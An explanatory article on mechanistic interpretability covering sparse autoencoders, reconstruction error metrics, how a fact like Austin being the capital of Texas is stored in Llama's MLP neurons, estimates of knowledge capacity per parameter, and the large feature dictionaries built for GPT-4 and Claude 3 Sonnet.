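# What is lost when a trained neural network is re-expressed in interpretable parts

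## How a trained network is turned into an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers start with a complete description of the network, since they can inspect every number inside it, but a person can't follow that description. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives the example of an account that goes neuron by neuron from input to output. It would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and each neuron would respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore rewrite the network in simpler parts, most often a large learned dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Every such rewriting leaves something out, and how much depends on where one looks and what unit one measures it in.

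### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers set by training. They determine what the network computes and stay the same for every input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each place in the network it produces a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called an activation, and it changes with the input.

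Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers connected by a residual stream. The stream is a running sum that starts as a vector representing the token, and each layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, through a row of hidden units called neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions that carry their output by about a hundred to one.

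The residual stream has no natural axes. Rotating it, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because the architecture applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties of the text.

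*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. It assumes that each feature, meaning any property of the input that the network itself represents, such as the text being in French, has its own direction in the space of activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions look slightly present too.

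The smallest case shows why superposition can be worthwhile despite the errors it causes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two features in a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the network keeps only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that feature 1 is present, and a negative $h$ means that feature 2 is. This rule fails only when both are present, because they cancel and give $h = 0$, the same value as when neither is present. This happens with probability $p^2$, which is very small if features are rare. A linear readout does much worse, because even the best one recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

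What researchers can learn from an activation depends on the tool they use to read it. They often use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a named property from activations. A low probe score does not prove that the property is absent. Neurons with mixed responses do not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both, although the features do not overlap and no information is lost.

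### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, one could try to find the directions by looking for a dictionary from which every activation can be built with a few entries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) called this approach, sparse dictionary learning, the most popular way of decomposing a network without naming the features in advance. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ in two steps:

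$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers $z$, called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent by its own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results. The two vectors $b$ are constant offsets. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and the average number of nonzero latents on a token is its L0.

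A feature is part of the network under study, while a latent is part of the dictionary. The separate term is deliberate, because whether a given latent matches any feature has to be investigated. Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), call latents "features", which presupposes that they match.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small:

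$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + S(z).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second keeps the list sparse, and designs differ mainly in this term and in the function $\sigma$. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and $S(z) = \lambda \sum_i z_i \|W_{\text{dec},i}\|_2$, which penalizes the size of every active latent. Without the factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|_2$, the length of the latent's direction, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions to match. In a TopK dictionary, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ and no penalty is needed. A JumpReLU dictionary gives each latent a threshold below which it counts as zero, and adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, regardless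 of its size.

Whatever the design, the reconstruction falls short of the activation by some vector

$$e = x - \hat{x},$$

the error vector. It has the same dimensions as the activation and it is different for every token. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study this leftover under the name "dark matter", by analogy with the unseen mass in astronomy.

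To put one number on it, researchers average over many tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, a score of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a bad enough dictionary can score above 1. The FVU is an average over directions in which each direction counts in proportion to its variance, so an error along a direction where activations hardly vary barely registers, even if later layers depend on it.

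Researchers therefore also run a behavioural test. They replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the rest of the model, and record how much the cross-entropy loss rises. Cross-entropy loss is an average penalty, measured in nats, that grows as the model gives less probability to the true next token. The replacement is a form of ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a computation to see what changes.

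### An example by hand

For example, suppose a network's activations have two dimensions and a token has the activation $(3, 4)$. The dictionary has two latents, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and may use only one per token. With the offsets set to zero, the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction, which gives 3 and 4, and keeps the larger value. The reconstruction is therefore $(0, 4)$, and the error vector is $(3, 0)$. The squared length of the error is 9 and that of the activation is $9 + 16 = 25$, so the reconstruction loses $9/25$, or 36 percent, of the activation's squared length.

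This is a share of one token's squared length, measured from the origin. Distances in the FVU are measured from the mean activation instead. If the mean over the dataset were $(3, 0)$, this token would contribute 16 to the denominator rather than 25, and the same error would be a share of $9/16$.

Adding a latent with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the dictionary removes the error. The activation extends $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$ units along this direction, more than the 3 and 4 units along the existing ones, so the new latent is selected. Still only one latent is active, and the reconstruction is $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$.

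The new latent may represent a feature that the narrow dictionary missed, but the wide dictionary's zero error does not establish this. The network might instead have two features, along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, that were both present on this token. In that case, the narrow dictionary had the right directions but allowed too few active latents, and the wide one reached zero error by adding a latent for the combination. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that, in the limit, a dictionary could have one latent for every data point, which would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

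An error can also remain when the direction is exactly right. Suppose the dictionary uses the ReLU design, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of latent, and has learned the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Training then minimises $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent is 4.5, so the reconstruction is 10 percent too short. This shrinkage leaves 1 percent of the squared length unexplained.

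### From the weights to a sentence in English

Turning a trained network into a full explanation takes five stages, and something can be lost at each step from one stage to the next. Reconstruction error arises at only one of these steps.

1. The weights. They are complete, and on their own close to unreadable.
2. Activations on a dataset. Researchers run the network on a body of text and record what it produces at a chosen place. Delisle and Tan, for instance, mostly use five million tokens of Wikipedia text and the output of each model's middle layer. Anything that a network does only on other kinds of text never enters such a record, and no later step can bring it back.
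3. Latents. A dictionary rewrites the recorded activations, and the error vector is what it fails to rewrite.
4. Links between latents. A list of active latents shows what the network represents on a token but not how one thing leads to another. To trace that, researchers estimate how much each latent contributes to later ones, often with transcoders (sparse dictionaries that imitate what an MLP layer computes) and with error nodes that carry the error vector along so that the total stays exact.
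5. Descriptions in words. Someone, or more often another language model, looks at the texts on which a latent is active and writes down what they have in common.

Some methods skip stages. A linear probe maps activations directly to a property that a person has already named. Other methods split up the weights instead of training a dictionary on activations.

### Lost, scattered, or not understood

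An explanation can omit something the network represents for three reasons, each of which requires a different remedy.

The information may be gone, in the sense that no method could compute it from the latents. For example, when the widened dictionary above is given the activation $(4, 3)$, its three latents measure 4, 3 and 4.8, so it keeps only the last and records 4.8. Given $(2.88, 3.84)$, it records 4.8 on the same latent. The two activations therefore have the same code, and the difference between them remains only in the error vector, which is a good reason to keep that vector.

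The information may also be present but scattered across several latents. Consider a dictionary with the same three directions but two active latents per token, and an encoder that divides the activation between them so that the pieces add up to it. It can write $(4, 3)$ as $1.75 \times (1, 0) + 3.75 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, with $z_1 = 1.75$ and $z_3 = 3.75$. The reconstruction is exact, but neither latent equals the first coordinate, 4. That coordinate is $z_1 + 0.6\,z_3$, so anyone who inspects the latents one at a time will miss it. Real dictionaries scatter information much more widely. Shi and colleagues describe a result of Makelov and colleagues (2025) on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In that model, a two-valued property (which of two positions a name occupies in a sentence) was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident common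 theme.

Information theory has a way to express the difference between gone and scattered. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) defines the usable information that a representation $Z$ holds about a quantity $Y$ as

$$I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) - L_{CE}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before observing $Z$, and $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy that remains after a predictor from a limited class uses $Z$ to predict $Y$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a representation may hold a lot of information but very little that a given predictor can use. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences speak of representation, notes that with a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents which object a person is looking at. The retina holds all the information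 needed to identify the object, but extracting it takes much of a visual system.

People accept an error vector because a dictionary may make the rest of the activation easier to read. The latents can't contain more information than the activation they are computed from, but more of that information may be usable. Whether dictionaries achieve this is an empirical question. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on latents with traditional probes over more than 100 datasets, in conditions chosen to favour the latents, and found no improvement. As a caveat, the paper notes that even a dictionary of the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

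The remaining case is information that is held in one latent, or a few, but that no person has understood. The mathematical form includes this information, but a correct description of it is missing, and descriptions are hard to check. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept is present in the text whenever the latent is active, and whether changing the latent changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept. For the first test, they had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each latent against a rubric. Strong activations fitted the proposed descriptions very well, but these latents had been chosen because they had straightforward interpretations. Neither test covers texts in which the concept is present but the latent is inactive, so a description can pass both and still be far too broad.

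A good average grade is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which part of the dictionary stayed frozen at its random starting values. Given written descriptions of this dictionary's latents, language models could predict when the latents would be active almost as well as they could for a fully trained dictionary (0.87 against 0.90).

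### Three units that do not convert

Researchers report the unexplained remainder of a network in at least three ways. Shi and colleagues compare them and warn that these similar-looking percentages measure different things. Unexplained variance is a share of the squared length of activations, averaged over tokens. Unexplained influence is the share of weighted paths from input to output in a traced computation that run through an error node. Unexplained prompts are the share of tested prompts for which the researchers judged the resulting explanation unsatisfying.

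The two-dimensional example shows that the share of variance in the error does not determine the error's influence on the next layer. The error vector was $(3, 0)$, with 36 percent of the squared length. If the next layer responds only to the second coordinate, the error has no influence and the reconstruction has all of it. If the layer responds only to the first coordinate, the error has all of the influence, and the latent that explains 64 percent of the squared length contributes nothing. The shares of influence match the shares of squared length if the layer happens to respond along $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the reconstruction supplies 3.2 of the 5 units and the error 1.8.

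Influence along paths also depends on their length. If each step has a 10 percent chance of passing through an error node, independently of the others, 81 percent of two-step paths avoid the errors, but only 66 percent of four-step paths do. A tool that describes the same computation in fewer steps will therefore score better even if its errors at each step are no smaller.

A count of prompts with satisfactory explanations is even less directly tied to FVU, because a person judges each explanation with a yes or a no. That person may reject an explanation in which latents carry nearly all the influence because of one error node at the crucial step, yet accept another that has large errors elsewhere. The count also depends on which prompts the researchers picked. Two teams studying the same model and dictionary, with the same FVU, could report very different shares if one tries short factual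 questions and the other tries long passages of reasoning.

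## A fact stored in the weights of a language model

Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so the model has to supply both from its weights. The weights hold this knowledge whether or not anyone asks about Dallas, but activations, which most interpretability tools start from, exist only while the model processes text. A fact can therefore be lost in going from weights to activations, before anyone trains a dictionary.

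### An MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described MLP layers as memories made of pairs. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, the key, and a vector of output weights, the value. The layer's output is a sum over its neurons, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes out in roughly this form:

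$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i\,v_i + b, \qquad h_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants. The product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the stream matches the neuron's pattern, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, that suppresses weak matches. The result $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the output vector $v_i$ is added to the stream. Training fixes $v_i$, so afterwards the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector.

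Suppose that one coordinate $a$ of the residual stream is 1 when the text is about Texas and 0 otherwise, and another coordinate $b$ is 1 when the text asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. A neuron with the activation $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is active only when both are 1. In its last step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the token's vector with the residual stream. If the neuron's output vector points toward the vector for "Austin", its activity raises the score of "Austin", and this one neuron stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

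Llama models use a newer design, the gated MLP or SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the results:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The first factor is the gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so a neuron with a closed gate adds very little. Multiplying the two factors makes it easy to require two conditions at once. If $g_i \cdot x = 4b$ and $u_i \cdot x = a$, the activation is 3.93 when the text is a request for the capital of Texas and zero when either condition fails. Unlike a ReLU neuron, this neuron can also subtract its output vector, which happens when the second factor is negative while the gate is open.

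Geva and colleagues found that people could recognise the text patterns that keys respond to. These patterns tended to be shallow in lower layers and more semantic in upper ones. The values favoured tokens likely to come right after the pattern, especially in the upper layers. In the models they described, feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of all parameters. The share is similar in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 such layers with 14,336 neurons each. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, so together the neurons account for 5.6 billion of the model's 8.0 billion parameters.

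Facts can be stored in attention weights, not only in MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained some transformers without MLP layers. After enough training, these stored almost as much knowledge per parameter as ordinary transformers.

### From Dallas to Austin

The one-neuron memory above is much tidier than anything in a trained model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by a gradient, the rate at which the model's output scores change with that activation. To compute the gradient, they treated the model's nonlinear steps as linear, freezing some of the terms at their values for this question. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent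 of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

This left 257 of the model's 458,752 neurons. The researchers hand-picked 23 of these whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. The order of the layers roughly matches the order of the reasoning. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, the neurons for saying a capital in layers 17 to 23, and those for saying "Austin" in layers 30 and 31. The other two groups concern the words "capital" and "state".

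The fact that Dallas is in Texas lies in how neurons such as these 23 combine, not in any one of them. According to the descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "Austin" neurons promotes or responds to words ending in "un".

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's next word. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. They also varied a single neuron from the group for saying a capital across 50 questions of this kind, and in most of them this made the model name the state instead of its capital.

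These tests are good evidence that the 23 labelled neurons matter, but they don't show that those neurons are sufficient. The six-group account leaves out the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Many neurons for one fact, one neuron for two

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) traced facts in open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. It usually takes changes to many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

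How readable the fact is depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows that Dallas is in Texas can see why a Houston neuron would be involved, but one who doesn't would have trouble recovering the fact from a list of neurons for Houston, places in Texas and capitals. In the terms used earlier, the fact is present but scattered, and it is already scattered in the weights.

One neuron can also serve several facts. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce the token "John" in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Whenever its gate is open, its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector $w$ from the stream, and the direction $-w$ promotes "John". For instance, if the gate's input were 2 and the second factor were −3, the activation would be $1.76 \times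 (-3) = -5.3$, and the neuron would add $-5.3\,w$ to the stream.

A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron would find software security and the New Testament, and would probably conclude that it has two unrelated meanings. Its automated description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. The common element is in the output weights. Shone and Dunlap therefore look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. By that measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons in general are interpretable units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that they are, while inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token.

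Because facts share neurons, no single neuron can be deleted to remove just one fact. Switching off the "John" neuron to remove the model's information about password crackers would presumably also weaken its answer about the Gospel, though other neurons might well keep both answers correct.

### How much the weights can hold

Facts share neurons, so researchers can't determine how many facts a model holds by counting neurons. Instead, they test whole models on data whose information content they know exactly.

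Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100), an employer (263) and a pronoun (2), all drawn at random. The city where the person works follows from the employer and adds nothing. To specify one person therefore takes

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

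the same figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives for its own version of the test. The names take a few bits more. From the accuracy of a trained model, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, and divided by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and shapes, provided that each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances it was about 1 bit.

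These bits measure knowledge that the model can use. The training texts state each fact in different words, and the model can answer questions about it, such as when a particular person was born.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, counted something else. Their training data were sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and since there is no pattern to learn, a model can only memorise. The researchers measured how much shorter an encoding of the data becomes when the trained model is available to predict it:

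$$\text{memorised bits} = H(\text{data}) - H(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

They trained each model on larger and larger datasets until this number stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences. Across their models, the plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound because training doesn't necessarily find the best possible weights.

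Neither figure is limited by the number of bits used to store each weight. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits without losing any knowledge, although rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Researchers often put the two figures side by side, though they measure different things. The first counts facts that survive rewording and the second counts exact strings of random tokens, so the second, larger number doesn't correct the first. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless describes the second as a refinement of the first and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the 2-bit figure from the accuracy of unrounded models, and rounded the weights in a separate experiment. Morris and colleagues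 mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate made by quantization, the rounding of weights.

Later measurements show how much the figure depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter in its own family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. An adapter on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter.

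At 2 bits per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, which would be enough for the attributes of about 340 million of the invented people. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits of random tokens, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

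These totals are capacities, and nobody has made an inventory of the facts Llama actually stores. Its training data repeat some facts millions of times and others hardly at all, mixed with a great deal of text that contains nothing useful. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Adding a special token to the start of the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

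A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights. At 2 bits per weight, its share of the model's capacity is about 24,600 bits, enough to store the attributes of 500 invented people. A neuron reserved for a single fact would use almost none of that capacity, which makes it less surprising that facts share neurons.

### What a dataset of activations leaves out

If the text on which researchers record activations never mentions Texas and capitals together, the hypothetical Texas neuron has zero activation on every token, and its output vector never enters the residual stream. Replacing that vector with one for "Houston" would make the model wrong about the capital of Texas without changing any recorded number. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is not always exactly zero, because its gate may not close completely, but the effect may be too small to notice.

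Even when a neuron is active, the record shows its values and not the rule that produced them. Suppose that every text about Texas in the dataset also asks for its capital, and that no other text asks for one. Then $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and three different neurons would leave identical records:

| Text | $\text{ReLU}(a)$ | $\text{ReLU}(b)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Texas (in the dataset) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
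| Neither (in the dataset) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of Ohio (not in the dataset) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Texas weather (not in the dataset) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron responds to Texas, the second to questions about capitals, and the third to the two together. We could tell them apart by their activations only if we had the missing texts, but we can do so immediately from their input weights.

Recording more of the same text doesn't help much. The five-million-token sample that Delisle and Tan mostly use would yield 20 billion numbers from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, more than twice the number of weights in the model, but it covers few facts. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies takes roughly 70 tokens to state its 47.6 bits. If the whole sample were that dense and no person appeared twice, it would state 3.4 million bits, about 0.02 percent of the 16 billion that the model could hold.

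This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because a text can activate facts it doesn't state. A Google DeepMind team studied how early MLP layers take the tokens of an athlete's name and look up the athlete's sport. The activations may therefore encode the sport even when the text doesn't mention it, though the text must still include the name.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts, so most of its stored knowledge is unused on any given token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 experts, which used 8.8 percent of their parameters per token. The models' knowledge capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, which suggests that capacity depends more on total parameters than on active ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that two mixture-of-experts models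 kept most of their knowledge of rare words when their weights were heavily rounded, which also suggests that knowledge depends on total rather than active parameters.

The fraction of variance unexplained doesn't reflect any of this, because a fact that no recorded token evoked adds nothing to the error or the total variance. A dictionary could reconstruct every recorded activation perfectly without containing a latent for the fact. The obvious remedy is to use a more varied dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists kinds of text that would make a harder test of the claims about neurons, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and novel patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Another remedy is to decompose the weights directly.

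A dataset can also include questions about a fact that don't make the model recall it. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the weights lack the fact.

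The difference matters most when someone has deliberately tried to remove knowledge. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who recorded activations only on questions such a model now gets wrong could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

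## Dictionaries of millions of features for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

A dictionary can miss a concept even when it appears in the text and the model can recall it. Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024, could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in a dictionary with 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

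Anthropic published its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Until then, most researchers had trained small dictionaries on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Both models are now obsolete, but later papers still cite the two teams' measurements of what their dictionaries missed.

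Public releases since then have tended to cover more places in a network with smaller dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The "millions" must be a total across dictionaries, since the smallest model has 28 layers, and a 65,000-latent dictionary at three places in each layer adds up to 5.5 million latents. On attention-layer outputs, the 65,000-latent dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-latent ones with the same L0. Companies don't have to publish their internal dictionaries, so the largest ones in 2026 may be much bigger than any of these.

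### Which concepts get their own latent

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance (an FVU of 0.35 or less). The share of latents that were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2 percent in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, roughly 12 million.

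To check whether a concept such as a borough had its own latent, the researchers gave Sonnet a short text that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote descriptions of these latents, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept. A concept can fail this test and still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may also have been represented by several latents together, so the 60 percent is the share of concepts with their own latent, not the share of information preserved.

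Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often its name came up. The researchers tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each group and the frequency of each name in text like the dictionary's training data. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose name appeared at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

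Templeton and colleagues suggest that this pattern may come from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. They couldn't tell whether the dictionary's training or Sonnet's mattered, because the two training texts were so similar that a name rare in one was also rare in the other, and Sonnet itself may have represented rare concepts differently.

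Some of the additional latents in a wider dictionary divided up concepts that a smaller one already had. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each more specific. Other latents represented new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. The number of added latents therefore overstates the number of new concepts. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They estimated that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

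### How 98 percent of the loss can equal 10 percent of the compute

The GPT-4 dictionary used a TopK design and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error vector. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents were dead in tests.

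They then substituted the reconstruction into GPT-4 and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. A rise in nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into a score called loss recovered. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it in this way:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{dict}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

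Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{dict}}$ is the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces it (zero ablation). A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and a dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0 percent.

The problem with this measure is its large denominator. Setting the whole residual stream to zero partway through a model destroys everything the earlier layers have computed, and the loss becomes so enormous that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the dictionary raises it to 3, and zero ablation raises it to 12. The dictionary recovers 90 percent of the loss, even though a rise of 1 nat is very large for a language model.

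Mean ablation, which inserts the average activation instead of zeros, is a stricter baseline. If it raised the loss to 7 nats, the same dictionary would score 80 percent. A "dictionary" that ignores its input and always outputs the mean conveys nothing about the token. With these numbers it would still score 50 percent against zero ablation, but it always scores 0 against mean ablation. Zero ablation remains popular partly because it requires no further choices, whereas the mean depends on the text used to compute it.

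Gao and colleagues reported that their dictionary scored 98.2 percent against zero ablation, but only in a footnote, because they considered the score misleading. They preferred to measure how much training compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted, and found that it was 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites this figure as an example of the performance lost by using interpretable latents.

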